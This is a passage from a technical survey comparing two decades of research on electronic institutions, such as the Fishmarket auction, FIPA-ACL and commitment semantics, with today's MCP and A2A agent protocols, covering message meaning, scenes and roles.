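# Electronic institutions and today's AI agent protocols: what two decades of research on rule-governed software agents offers

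## What electronic institutions were, and what agent protocols do now

An electronic institution is a formally specified environment that defines what participating software agents may say and do, and enforces those rules. An agent here means software that pursues goals on someone's behalf and decides its own actions, such as a program that bids for its owner at an auction. Researchers began work on the idea in the mid-1990s, many of them at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona. Within about ten years they had tools that let engineers specify an institution, test it and open it to other people's agents. The tools worked, but few of the institutions went into lasting use.

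Language-model agents, which use a large language model to decide what to do, have made the old problem practical again because they call on other companies' software and, increasingly, on other companies' agents. Two open standards now handle such exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects language-model applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. Although their designers did not set out to build institutions, both standards occupy the position the Barcelona researchers intended for an institution, between agents whose owners have no particular reason to trust one another. They supply some parts of an institution and leave the rest to the developers who build on them.

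### Why the rules had to come from outside

A company that writes every agent in a system can write the rules into the agents. That does not work in an open multi-agent system, which agents from different and possibly untrusted parties can join and leave. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues) describes open systems in which nobody knows the participants in advance, the set of participants changes over time, different people write the agents in different programming languages, and each agent acts to maximise its own utility. According to *Modeling Agent Institutions* (Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues), the operator of such a system does not know the agents' goals, cannot control how they decide, and cannot assume that they will comply.

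The institution can regulate only the messages between agents, including which ones get through and what follows from them. *Engineering Open Multi-Agent Systems as Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, de la Cruz and colleagues, 2004) concludes that self-interested agents will not follow a specification merely because it exists, so the institution has to run on infrastructure that enforces it.

Electronic institutions were modelled on human society. Arcos and colleagues argue that people already use institutions to deal with strangers who want different things. This analogy is fairly thin evidence, since people also sign two-party contracts, ask around about reputations, or just look after themselves, which is roughly how much of the web works. Noriega's *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1999), the book version of the 1997 doctoral thesis that started this line of work, also gives a more practical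 reason. People may not accept some real applications of agents unless somebody restricts what the agents can do and keeps them accountable. This argument assumes only that owners hesitate to let a program spend money among strangers.

### The fish market at Blanes

Pablo Noriega's thesis studies the fish auction house, or *llotja*, of Blanes, on the Catalan coast. In many fishing villages, the catch is auctioned twice a day. Blanes was partly a convenient choice, since IIIA used to be based there, and Noriega's earlier work on Compranet, the Mexican government's procurement system, influenced the choice of auctions.

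The sale follows a downward-bidding protocol, in which the price falls until a buyer stops it and buys the lot. Noriega was at least as interested in the arrangements around the sale. The market sets rules for how sellers present and deliver their goods, who may buy and sell, how people must behave on the site, and what happens about the commitments they make in public. Staff tag the boxes as they come off the boats, and a buyer needs credit with the house. Before the bidding starts, the house has settled most of what two strangers would otherwise have to work out between themselves.

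The software version, called the Fishmarket, reproduced the auction house as well as its price rule. It had separate conversations for registering sellers, admitting buyers, bidding, validating credit and delivering goods. To enforce the restrictions, Noriega proposed giving each outside agent a governor, a software agent that belongs to the institution and carries all messages to and from that outside agent. The Fishmarket also served as a test bed where trading agents written by different people could compete.

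Auctions are about the easiest case to choose because, as Ramon López de Mántaras and Carles Sierra acknowledge in the book's foreword, their very clearly defined protocols make them easier to formalise and automate. Noriega said the project started with a toy problem, and argued that its concepts extend to other auctions and to less structured dealings, including negotiation by argument. He may be right, but a fish auction has a known list of moves and a clear end, and much of the work that people now give to language-model agents has neither.

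The researchers took the general idea behind the fish market from economics, in particular from Douglass North's account of institutions as the rules of the game in a society. Fornara and colleagues point out that this was a choice among rival accounts. North and Elinor Ostrom take an institution to be the conventions themselves, separate from the organisations that put them into practice, while Herbert Simon takes institutions to be organisations, complete with rules and procedures. The agent researchers side with North in principle, but Fornara and colleagues concede that in practice the researchers tend to identify the institution with the running computer system and the firm that operates it.

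The distinction helps in understanding MCP and A2A, which are conventions in North's sense and nothing more. Anyone may implement them, and no equivalent of an auction house admits the parties or checks their credit.

### Four elements and two tools

The Barcelona model has four elements. Arcos and colleagues illustrate them with a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices.

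The dialogical framework is everything the participants must share in order to talk. It contains the roles, an ontology (a shared formal vocabulary that fixes what the terms in messages refer to) and the permitted kinds of illocution. An illocution is a message treated as an act, such as a request or an offer. FIPA-ACL, the best-known standard agent language of that period, is also based on this view of messages. The double auction needs only three kinds of illocution: inform, request and failure. It has four roles. Outside agents can be traders, buyers or sellers, but only the institution's own staff agents can be trade managers.

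All interaction in an electronic institution happens inside scenes. A scene is a structured group conversation with its own roles, states and permitted messages. An agent's role and the current state of the conversation determine what it may say. In an English auction, for instance, a bid must exceed the last one.

The performative structure is the network of scenes and the rules for how agents in each role move between them. In the double auction, traders first enter a meeting room, where the trade manager matches them by the goods they are interested in. They then move to a trading room, each becoming a buyer or a seller on the way.

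Under a norm, an agent that sends a certain message in one scene must send a certain other message in another scene. For example, a buyer who wins a lot could have to pay in a later settlement scene. The model recognises only messages as actions, so even "paying" is a message, and somebody has to connect it to actual money.

Engineers write all this down with ISLANDER, a graphical editor that appeared in 2002. Before any agent enters, ISLANDER also checks the structure of the specification to ensure that agents can reach every scene open to their role, that none of them gets stuck, that they can always find the exit, and that an agent under an obligation can get to the scene where it has to fulfil it. AMELI, a later middleware, runs the specification. According to Esteva and colleagues, it can interpret any ISLANDER specification without extra code. It records the state of the institution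 and checks each action an agent attempts against that record and the specification.

By 2004 the Barcelona group could demonstrate how to draw an institution, simulate it with different populations of agents, and then run it. One of the companion tools generated the skeleton of an agent in Java and left its designer to fill in the decision-making. A language model can now supply much of that decision-making, which makes the group's work on the institutions themselves more interesting than it was.

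Other groups built related models. OperA, from Virginia Dignum's dissertation, later contributed to a framework called OMNI, which groups agents' activities into scenes around a collective goal and regulates each scene with norms. MOISE+, by Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier, describes an organisation through its roles and groups, its goals and plans, and the obligations and permissions that link them. Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction, the simplest of these models, has a common law and a controller beside each agent that checks messages against that law, but no network of scenes.

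### What MCP standardises

MCP dates from 25 November 2024, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). Anthropic created it and has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. Versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The next release is scheduled for 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

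The Model Context Protocol connects a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant. It contains one client for each outside connection, and each client connects to a server, a program that offers tools or data. The protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather query as an example. The client can begin with a discovery request, and the server replies with its supported versions, capabilities and name. The client then requests the list of tools. One tool reports current weather, and its schema requires a location and limits the units to metric, imperial or kelvin. The language model picks this tool, the client sends a call with "San Francisco" and "imperial" filled in, and the server returns text giving 68°F and partly cloudy skies.

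Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for jobs that take longer than that. The server answers the call with a task identifier instead of a result, and the client checks the task's status at intervals. The status can be working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. Once the task is completed, the server's reply contains whatever an ordinary call would have returned. The client may request cancellation at any time, but the server does not have to stop.

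The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer any request. Developers had asked for this change because it makes large services more reliable and easier to scale.

It also takes MCP further from the institutional design. AMELI checks a message against what has gone before, whereas an MCP server, at the level of the protocol, infers nothing from earlier requests. If a shopping basket has to persist between calls, the server issues an identifier that the model must pass back every time. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also forbids a server to vary its list of available tools as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. The list may vary with the caller's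 authorisation, which is roughly equivalent to a role, but it cannot reflect the stage that a particular conversation has reached, as a scene would require. A server's owner can still program it to refuse a call that comes too early, but the rule is then in one company's code, where the other parties cannot read it beforehand and no tool like ISLANDER can examine it.

MCP is also weak at establishing identity. A server reports its own name and nobody verifies it, so Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) tells clients not to rely on that name for security decisions. Authorisation is handled separately and more strictly, but the maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that it assumes a person will give consent in a browser. They are still working on how an agent should prove its own identity or pass narrower authority to a sub-agent.

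### What A2A standardises

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The first stable specification, version 1.0, followed in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0 still appears to be current, because MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list protocol version 1.0.0 for the release of 2 November 2026.

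MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent delegate work to another. A2A's designers treat the second agent as opaque, so the delegating agent learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or plans. The Barcelona researchers started from much the same assumption.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a planner agent that needs a driving route from a vendor's agent it has not used before. The planner first fetches the vendor's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the vendor's domain that gives the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate. It then sends a message asking for a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. The vendor's agent either answers straight away or opens a task and returns an identifier. The task moves from submitted to working, and may pause there if the vendor's agent needs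 more input or authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Meanwhile, the planner can poll for the status, hold a connection open for updates, or give an address where the vendor's agent can send them. The route comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output.

A2A does keep state and enforces some rules. A client gets an error if it sends a message to a finished task, and so does an agent that starts a task and then sends a plain message on the same stream. Ghumare reports that servers running version 0.3 tolerated that mixture, but under 1.0 they reject it. These rules about who may send what and when are the closest either protocol comes to a scene, but they govern only the form of the exchange. The vendor's agent itself marks the task as completed, and none of these rules covers whether the route avoids tolls, what the vendor may charge, or what happens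 if the agent accepts the job and does it badly.

None of this has deterred users. MCP's main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, though that figure counts developers' installations and is little evidence of what the agents then do. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations back A2A, and the examples there are closer to the old idea of an open system. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to phone makers' assistants in this way, so a user can ask the assistant to place a WeChat call.

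### The elements side by side

MCP usually connects an agent to a tool, which has no interests of its own, so A2A is the fairer comparison. In the table, "empty" means that the protocol itself doesn't provide the function, but builders can and do add missing functions. Google Cloud and PayPal, for example, are extending A2A with a protocol for authorising payments, and the Agentic AI Foundation assigns policy to a separate project, agentgateway, which sits between agent systems and the infrastructure they run on.

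| Element of an electronic institution | Nearest counterpart in MCP (2026-07-28) | Nearest counterpart in A2A (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Illocutions: messages as acts, such as an offer or an acceptance | Technical requests only: discover, list, call | Technical requests only: send a message, get or cancel a task |
| Ontology: one vocabulary for all participants | A schema for each tool, which each server's owner writes | Descriptions of skills on each Agent Card |
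| Roles that determine permitted actions | Host, client and server; the caller's authorisation can narrow the list of tools | Client and remote agent |
| Scene: a group conversation with states | Status of a single operation, in the optional Tasks extension | Task states, between two parties |
| Performative structure: movement between scenes | Empty | Empty; a context identifier can group related tasks, without rules on their order |
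| Norms: obligations that follow from earlier messages | Empty | Empty |
| Enforcement by the institution's own software | Empty; each server validates inputs and controls access to its own tools | Empty; each server returns errors for messages out of order |

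## How agents agree on what a message means

Two agents can exchange a well-formed message and still misunderstand each other. The receiver may mistake what the sender is doing, for example by taking a question about a price as an order, or may give a word a different meaning. Electronic institutions settled both matters before any agent joined, with a fixed list of illocutions for the first and a shared ontology for the second. MCP and A2A specify little about either and leave the rest to the language model that reads the message.

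### From speech acts to FIPA-ACL

Philosophers of language such as John Searle separate the content of an utterance from the act a speaker performs with it. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) illustrates this with the sentence "the door is open". With this same content, an agent can inform another agent that the door is open, request that it be open, or promise that it will be open.

Agent researchers turned this idea into a message format, with a label for the act and a separate slot for the content. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from a knowledge-sharing programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, was the first such language that many projects shared. Its labels, called performatives, include *tell* for stating that something is true, *ask-if* for asking whether it is, and *perform* for requesting an action (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, lecture notes,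 2013). But KQML's definitions were informal, and projects interpreted them differently. The language split into dialects, and agents from different projects still could not talk to each other.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to prevent a repeat by defining every act in formal logic. FIPA was a non-profit association registered in Geneva, with 56 members by June 2002, mostly companies and universities. It took most of its logic from Arcol, a language France Télécom had built for a program that helped a human user through conversation, and so had no reason to lie or bargain. FIPA (2002) eventually standardised a library of 22 acts, including inform, request, propose, accept-proposal and refuse.

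### One message, field by field

In one of the library's examples, agent *i* asks agent *j* who the British prime minister is, and *j* answers with an *inform* message. The message format, which FIPA (2002) standardized in December 2002, has thirteen fields, and the answer uses six of them.

| Field | Value in *j*'s answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | inform | Type of act; the only compulsory field |
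| sender | *j* | Agent that performs the act |
| receiver | *i* | Agent or agents for whom the sender intends it |
| content | The UK prime minister = "Tony Blair" (in logical notation) | What the act is about |
| ontology | world-politics | Vocabulary that gives the symbols in the content their meaning |
| in-reply-to | query0 | Label of the message that *j* is answering |
| language | omitted | Formal language of the content |
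| encoding | omitted | How the sender encoded the content |
| reply-to | omitted | A different agent to which replies should go |
| protocol | omitted | Conversation pattern to which the message belongs |
| conversation-id | omitted | Label common to all messages in one conversation |
| reply-with | omitted | Label that the receiver should quote in its reply |
| reply-by | omitted | Latest time for a reply |

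The rules allow a sender to leave out the language if the receiver can be expected to know it, and even the ontology if everyone in the community already understands it. But FIPA specifies no way to work out a missing value, and it warns that implementations that omit fields may fail to interoperate. Its own example works only because *i* and *j* already share the language that *i* used in the question.

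The logic comes on top of the format. With *s* for the sender, *r* for the receiver and φ for the content, the definition of *inform* is:

- Precondition: B<sub>s</sub> φ ∧ ¬B<sub>s</sub> (Bif<sub>r</sub> φ ∨ Uif<sub>r</sub> φ)
- Intended effect: B<sub>r</sub> φ

B<sub>s</sub> φ means that *s* believes φ. Bif<sub>r</sub> φ means that *r* has a settled belief about φ, either way, and Uif<sub>r</sub> φ means that *r* leans one way without being sure. So *j* may send *i* the message that Blair is prime minister only if *j* believes it and does not believe that *i* already has a view on the matter. By sending the message, *j* intends *i* to believe the statement too. On receiving it, *i* may conclude only that *j* believes the statement and wants *i* to believe it. Whether *i* then believes it depends on how far *i* trusts *j*.

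The definition of *request*, for an action *a*, also refers to intentions:

- Precondition: FP(a)[s\r] ∧ B<sub>s</sub> Agent(r, a) ∧ ¬B<sub>s</sub> I<sub>r</sub> Done(a)
- Intended effect: Done(a)

The sender must believe that *r* would be the one to perform *a*, and must not believe that *r* already intends to do it. The first term adds any preconditions of *a* that concern the sender's state of mind. Here too, the receiver may refuse or be busy with something else.

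Despite this precision, FIPA required an agent to implement only one act, *not-understood*, which an agent uses to report that it could not understand a message. Any other act the agent implemented had to follow the logical definition, but FIPA acknowledged in an annex that it had no way to test whether an agent did so.

### Singh's objection

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that no test could determine whether an agent complied with the standard. If one agent informs another that it is raining, an observer has to know whether the first agent believes this to judge whether it has complied. Most programs contain no data structure labelled "beliefs", and two programs whose "beliefs" structures are identical can still behave differently. If designers are instead allowed to say what their programs believe, they can make any program compliant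 by adding a comment to the code.

FIPA's annex comes close to that alternative by allowing an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the programming assumptions of a simple Java program. This made the standard easy to adopt because developers didn't have to build agents that reason about beliefs, but it also meant that outsiders had no explicit goals or intentions to inspect.

Singh also had practical complaints. FIPA's definitions assume sincere agents, and a footnote in the library puts insincere ones outside its scope, which is awkward for a language that traders might use. The precondition of *inform* also rules out some ordinary business talk, such as a buyer closing a negotiation with "so the price is $5" when both sides already know the price. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) concluded that a definition based on beliefs and intentions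 does not suit agents built by different people, because nobody can determine these states uniformly.

Language models do not seem to weaken the objection much. An observer can ask a model what it believes, but the answer is another message from the model being checked. The model also usually runs on another company's servers, where the observer cannot inspect it.

### The life of a commitment

Singh instead proposed defining a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. The winning bidder at a Sotheby's auction owes the price whether or not they meant to pay, and the auctioneer doesn't need to know what they were thinking.

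*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) uses the notation C(x, y, r, u) for a commitment from agent *x* to agent *y* that if *r* comes about, *u* will too. Its main example is a merchant's discount quote, which Singh also describes in plain words in *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019). If the customer orders and pays at least 90% of the quoted amount within ten days of the quote, the merchant must ship within five days of the payment.

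Suppose the merchant creates the commitment by quoting €10 a unit on 1 June. On 6 June the customer orders 20 units and pays €180, 90% of the €200 price. This meets the condition, so the merchant's promise becomes unconditional (Chopra and Singh call it "detached"). If the merchant ships on 9 June, it discharges the commitment. If five days pass after the payment without a shipment, the merchant has violated the commitment. If the customer never pays, or pays only €150, the commitment expires and neither party has done anything wrong.

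Anyone with the records can determine each of these states without assuming anything about what the merchant believed. Chopra and Singh define the states as database queries, so a merchant could list its violated commitments much as it lists its unpaid invoices.

Commitments are hard to write correctly. Chopra and Singh start with the obvious version, in which, for any price and any item, if the customer pays the price, the merchant will deliver the item. Read literally, this obliges the merchant to deliver every item in return for a single payment. A second version limits delivery to the item the customer paid for, but it lets the customer choose both the item and the price, so the merchant has promised to sell anything for any amount. The third version captures the intended meaning by requiring the payment to match an offer from the merchant. Human readers make these corrections without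 noticing, and language models probably make most of them too. But an exchange in ordinary prose contains no evidence that both sides made the same corrections.

The parties to a commitment need matching records, because they can disagree about its status if only one of them has logged a payment. A shipment can also be recorded when nothing was shipped. The notation doesn't specify which product "item" refers to, so the merchant and the customer also need a shared vocabulary.

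### What the institution fixed, and what it cost newcomers

The dialogical framework of an electronic institution defined the agents' shared vocabulary in advance. The institution also avoided most of Singh's objection. Its illocutions were much like FIPA's, but the middleware checked them against roles and the state of the conversation, so it didn't need to know what the agents believed. A bid in the Fishmarket was valid if a buyer with enough credit made it during the bidding, even if the buyer was bluffing.

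The drawback was that before a new agent could take part, its developer had to learn the institution's ontology, translate the agent's data into those terms, pick one of the available roles, and program the agent to send and understand the permitted messages. The tool that generated a skeleton agent helped with the messages, but the developer still had to work out what "lot" or "grade" meant in the owner's stock database. Very little of this work carried over to the next institution, which had its own ontology.

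If 20 traders agree on terms in pairs, they need 190 agreements, but with a common vocabulary each trader needs only one translation. This saves work when there are many participants who come back often, as in a fish auction. For an agent that wants a single toll-free route from a vendor it may never use again, the translation would take more work than the route is worth.

Someone also had to write the ontology. According to *Modeling Utility Ontologies in Agentcities*, ontology architects and domain experts must work together to build a shared understanding of a domain, but few projects had documented such collaboration, and the large projects involved mostly AI academics.

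### FIPA on the open internet

FIPA's standards had their largest public trial in Agentcities, in the early 2000s. *The Agentcities Network Architecture*, by Willmott, Dale and colleagues at universities and companies including Fujitsu and Motorola, describes it as an open worldwide network of platforms hosting diverse agents and services. According to the project plan on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, each platform would represent a real city and offer information and bookings for its restaurants, hotels and theatres. Agents elsewhere could combine these into new services. One of the plan's milestones was true interoperability "at the semantic level".

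According to CORDIS, the project first had to make different implementations of the same FIPA standard work together. It built an online test suite, and developers then had to improve their implementations before the platforms would interoperate smoothly. Their experience fed back into the standard, and several other developers added FIPA compliance to join the network. This is the project's own, fairly positive account, but it suggests that the platforms could exchange messages reliably by the end.

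To do business, the agents on those platforms also had to understand the terms in each other's messages. The standard specified how a restaurant agent should label an *inform*, but the meaning of "table for four" depended on an ontology that the designers had to agree on separately. FIPA proposed an ontology service that could help agents pick a common vocabulary or translate between two. A tutorial titled *FIPA Ontology Service* describes it as optional and still experimental.

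The library of acts also left some details for agents to settle among themselves. With one act, an agent asks another to do something as soon as a condition becomes true, such as reporting when an alarm goes off. FIPA did not specify how often the receiver must check the condition, and advised agents to negotiate this beforehand if it mattered to them. Chopra and Singh found that the standard meanings were "rarely adequate" for agent applications generally, so developers added further meanings and left them undocumented. A new agent could therefore follow every published rule and still not know what the other agents' messages meant.

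FIPA never spread across the open web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, searched a large index of publications and found that the share of computer science papers on FIPA-ACL or agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 per 100,000. They attribute FIPA's failure mainly to agents that lacked the general reasoning to do anything valuable enough to justify such complex standards. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, argue instead that the language's formal ontologies were too heavy and that its ontology field was only a label, useless to agents that did not already have the same ontology. While the work was still going on, Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that the debate over semantics was crowding out practical problems.

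These explanations fit together reasonably well. A shared ontology took a lot of work, and the agents of the time could do little with it. The history therefore doesn't show whether a lighter vocabulary would have succeeded with more capable agents, a combination that roughly describes the situation today.

### What MCP and A2A leave to the model

MCP defines the structure of its messages quite tightly. They follow JSON-RPC, a general format for calling a function on another computer, so every request contains a method name and its parameters, and every response contains a result or an error. The tool's schema also specifies the type of each parameter and sometimes lists the allowed values. A client can therefore use the schema to catch a weather query with an unlisted unit, but not a query for a different San Francisco from the one the user meant.

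Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, make the same point with a tool called `book_flight`. The schema can require a date and a destination, but MCP cannot establish that the server and the calling agent agree on what booking a flight involves, such as whether the call only holds a seat or also charges a card. The tool's developer can explain this in the description, and the model will usually read it correctly, but neither the client nor the server can check that it has.

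An A2A request is typically text, and no field corresponds to FIPA's performative. If a vendor's agent replies "we can do that for €40", it may be giving an estimate, making an offer that binds the vendor, or accepting an earlier request. FIPA-ACL would have used a different performative for each of these, but under A2A the receiving model has to infer from the text which one is meant.

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols on nine features, three each for transport, message structure and meaning. Working mainly from the official specifications, they rated each protocol's support for each feature as explicit, partial, or little to none. At least twelve of the 18 explicitly support schemas. Only A2A, Agora and PXP clearly have explicit support for clarification (a way to ask what the other side meant), and ten protocols have little or none. MCP gets the lowest rating on all three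 features that concern meaning: clarification, shared context and verification.

The survey calls its comparison interpretive, and A2A's mark for clarification shows why. A2A gets full credit, although the survey states elsewhere that A2A does not specify how agents should negotiate the meaning of an ambiguous request. Both can be true if the credit is for letting an agent pause a task to get more input, but the agent still has to notice that it needs to ask. The low marks seem more reliable because they record what the specifications leave out.

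### Guess, ask, or look it up

Fleming and colleagues at Cisco tested how much a shared schema helps when a request is ambiguous. Their proposed protocol requires two agents to agree on a machine-readable description of a domain before they start. If a traveller then asks for a flight to New York, the receiving agent finds that "New York" does not identify an airport and sends back a formal query about that one parameter.

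They compared this with two simpler approaches, one in which the model guesses and one in which it may ask a question in ordinary language if it sees the need. The tests used about 2,000 general-knowledge questions and 330 flight-booking requests, with two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma. These are the results for the ambiguous items:

| Correct answers on ambiguous items | Guess | Ask in ordinary language | Shared schema |
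|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

Guessing was clearly the worst policy, but for flights, letting Sonnet ask in its own words achieved most of the improvement. When the protocol was run with Sonnet but without the schema's list of possible values, accuracy on the flight requests stayed at 72%, apparently because a model doesn't need a list of airlines to notice that the customer hasn't named one. On a sample of the general questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% for guessing. So the schema helped when the model could not have known which readings were possible, and otherwise mainly saved calls to the model.

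The experiment overstates how well every approach that asks questions performs, because a program with access to the right answer replied to every query. That program never misinterpreted a query and had no incentive to mislead. The authors ran each test once, on a system they had designed themselves.

### Do language models make shared ontologies unnecessary?

In July 2025 Stefano Mariani, a researcher at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, complained on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list that the new agent protocols were reinventing what already existed, and pointed to FIPA's standards. Samuele Marro of Oxford University partly agreed that older multi-agent research has lessons to offer, but replied that ontology-based languages do not map well to modern general-purpose agents that work in natural language (Marro, 2025).

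The main work for a newcomer was translating between its own terms and the institution's, which language models can do easily. They can also handle requests that no ontology's designer anticipated. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which the standards body Ecma International adopted in December 2025, depends on this ability. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each message contains the content, its format (usually text) and a subformat such as English. A model at each end converts the text to and from whatever structure its own system uses, so either side can change its database without telling the other.

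The opposite view is that natural language hides disagreements that a formal language would expose. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) describes a maintenance system in which one agent reports a "bearing failure" and asks another for the repair procedure. The second agent finds a procedure for a different type of bearing, and a third then estimates the cost from the wrong parts list. Each message is fluent and reasonable, so no agent has reason to object.

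In their alternative, agents send each other queries over a common knowledge graph, a database of parts, faults and procedures and the links between them. A message refers to bearing B-4521 by its entry in the graph. An *inform* commits the sender to the claim that its result is in the graph. The receiver can check this by running the query again, so the definition also meets Singh's demand for something public. On 500 constructed scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, they report 34% better accuracy than with free text and 73% fewer tokens exchanged between agents.

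However, that result comes from a single system, where all the agents use one graph and somebody has already merged its duplicate entries. Electronic institutions use the same solution, and it has the same drawback for newcomers. The result shows that a common vocabulary is worth having once it exists, but Marro doubts whether agents that have never met can get one without too much effort.

In practice the two sides differ less than they seem to. Xing and colleagues warn that meaning can drift as it passes between systems under NLIP, and they recommend structured attachments, references to ontologies and local validation rules where the domain calls for them. Agora, the protocol Marro pointed to, also keeps schemas. According to Yuan and colleagues, an Agora agent that receives an invalid message returns a structured error, and the sender can then correct the message or negotiate again. Neither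 design relies on a committee to write one vocabulary for everybody in advance.

Giving up shared ontologies in favor of natural language seems right, but it makes misunderstandings harder to detect. Under FIPA's approach, an agent that met an unfamiliar ontology could reply *not-understood*, and its developer would find out. A language model nearly always produces some interpretation, and a mistake in an order for parts, for example, may surface only when the parts arrive. This hardly matters for a restaurant recommendation. When money changes hands, agents probably still need fixed terms for a few things, such as the parties, the item, the amount, the deadline, and whether a message is an offer or an acceptance. This list would be far smaller than FIPA-era ontologies, and a language model could handle everything else.

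None of these experiments covers agents whose owners want different things. A seller's agent may benefit from the ambiguity in "we can do that for €40" and may have no reason to clear it up when the buyer's agent asks.

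## Scenes, roles and movement between them

Even when every agent understands an offer, it can arrive too late or come from an agent with no right to make it. A market therefore needs rules about who may speak and when, and about how a trader moves from registering to bidding to paying. In an electronic institution, a scene defines the rules for each conversation, and the performative structure defines the rules for moving between conversations.

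*Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) points out that earlier work had often considered only two agents at a time, whereas an institution involves many agents in different roles. It also says that past events should keep their consequences even if an individual agent has forgotten them. That would be useful for language-model agents, which can process only a limited amount of a conversation at once.

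### The parts of a scene

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, in *AMELI*, the 2004 paper that introduced the middleware, define a scene as a list of eleven parts:

s = ⟨R, CL, W, w<sub>0</sub>, W<sub>f</sub>, (WA<sub>r</sub>)<sub>r∈R</sub>, (WE<sub>r</sub>)<sub>r∈R</sub>, Θ, λ, min, Max⟩

The right-hand column of the table gives the values for the trading room of the double auction, which Arcos and colleagues specified in ISLANDER.

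| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the trading room |
|---|---|---|
| R | Roles in the scene | Trade manager, buyer, seller |
| CL | Communication language to which all messages belong | Inform, request and failure messages, with content in the logic language Prolog |
| W | States of the conversation | w0, w1, w2, w3 |
| w<sub>0</sub> | Initial state | w0 |
| W<sub>f</sub> | Final states | w2 |
| WA<sub>r</sub> | Access states, where an agent in role r may enter | Buyers and sellers: w0, w1. Trade manager: w0 |
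| WE<sub>r</sub> | Exit states, where an agent in role r may leave | Buyers and sellers: w0, w2. Trade manager: w2 |
| Θ | Directed edges between states | w0→w1, w1→w1, w0→w3, w1→w3, w3→w2 |
| λ | Label of each edge: a timeout, or a message pattern with any constraints | Offers, demands, timeouts, announcement of contracts |
| min | Fewest agents the scene needs in each role | One trade manager; no minimum for the others |
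| Max | Most agents the scene can take in each role | One trade manager; no limit for the others |

The room opens in w0. The first offer from a seller or demand from a buyer moves it to w1, where both sides can keep submitting until a timeout moves it to w3. The trade manager then matches offers with demands and announces the contracts to everyone, which moves the room to w2, where it closes. Another timeout moves the room from w0 to w3, so a room where nobody bids does not stay open forever.

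The exit states prevent anyone from bidding and then leaving before the matching. A buyer can enter at w0 and leave again, but once the room is in w1, the buyer has to stay until the trade manager has announced the contracts. The definition also requires at least one exit state for every role.

Edges carry message patterns because the designer does not know which agents will take part. The pattern for an offer is `inform(?s:seller, ?t:tradeMgr, offer(?offer))`, in which the terms with question marks are variables. When a seller makes an offer, the variables take on its values, and the scene stores them for the rest of the conversation so that later patterns can refer to them. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) prints the Fishmarket's admission scene in full. In that scene, a buyer's request fixes the names of the buyer and the admitter. The pattern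 for an acceptance reuses both names, so the acceptance must come from the admitter who received the request and go to the buyer who sent it.

Constraints also use the stored values. For example, Esteva and colleagues suggest a double auction in which buyers may accept only the lowest offer of the round, which the software can find among the offers already made. In a run they monitored, a buyer called BIGWire tried to demand 0 units at 18 euros, and the message failed because it violated a constraint.

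The formula gives each edge a single label, but the auction needs separate labels for offers and demands between w0 and w1. The ISLANDER tool evidently lets a designer draw both.

A more serious gap is that the graph does not contain the rule for matching offers with demands, which is what makes this a double auction. That rule is in the trade manager's own program. If a bug in that program favoured one seller, the trade manager's announcement would still fit the pattern on the last edge.

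### From one room to the next

An agent never goes directly from one scene to another. It first leaves for a transition, a junction that determines where it can go next and with whom. Esteva and colleagues define the whole network as:

PS = ⟨S, T, s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>Ω</sub>, E, f<sub>L</sub>, f<sub>T</sub>, f<sub>E</sub><sup>O</sup>, μ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the double auction |
|---|---|---|
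| S | Scenes | Entrance, meeting room, trading room, exit |
| T | Transitions | Junctions between these scenes |
| s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>Ω</sub> | Initial and final scene | Entrance and exit |
| E | Arcs, either from a scene to a transition or from a transition to a scene | Routes between the rooms |
| f<sub>L</sub> | Label of each arc: which agents may follow it, and in which roles | Traders continue as buyers or sellers |
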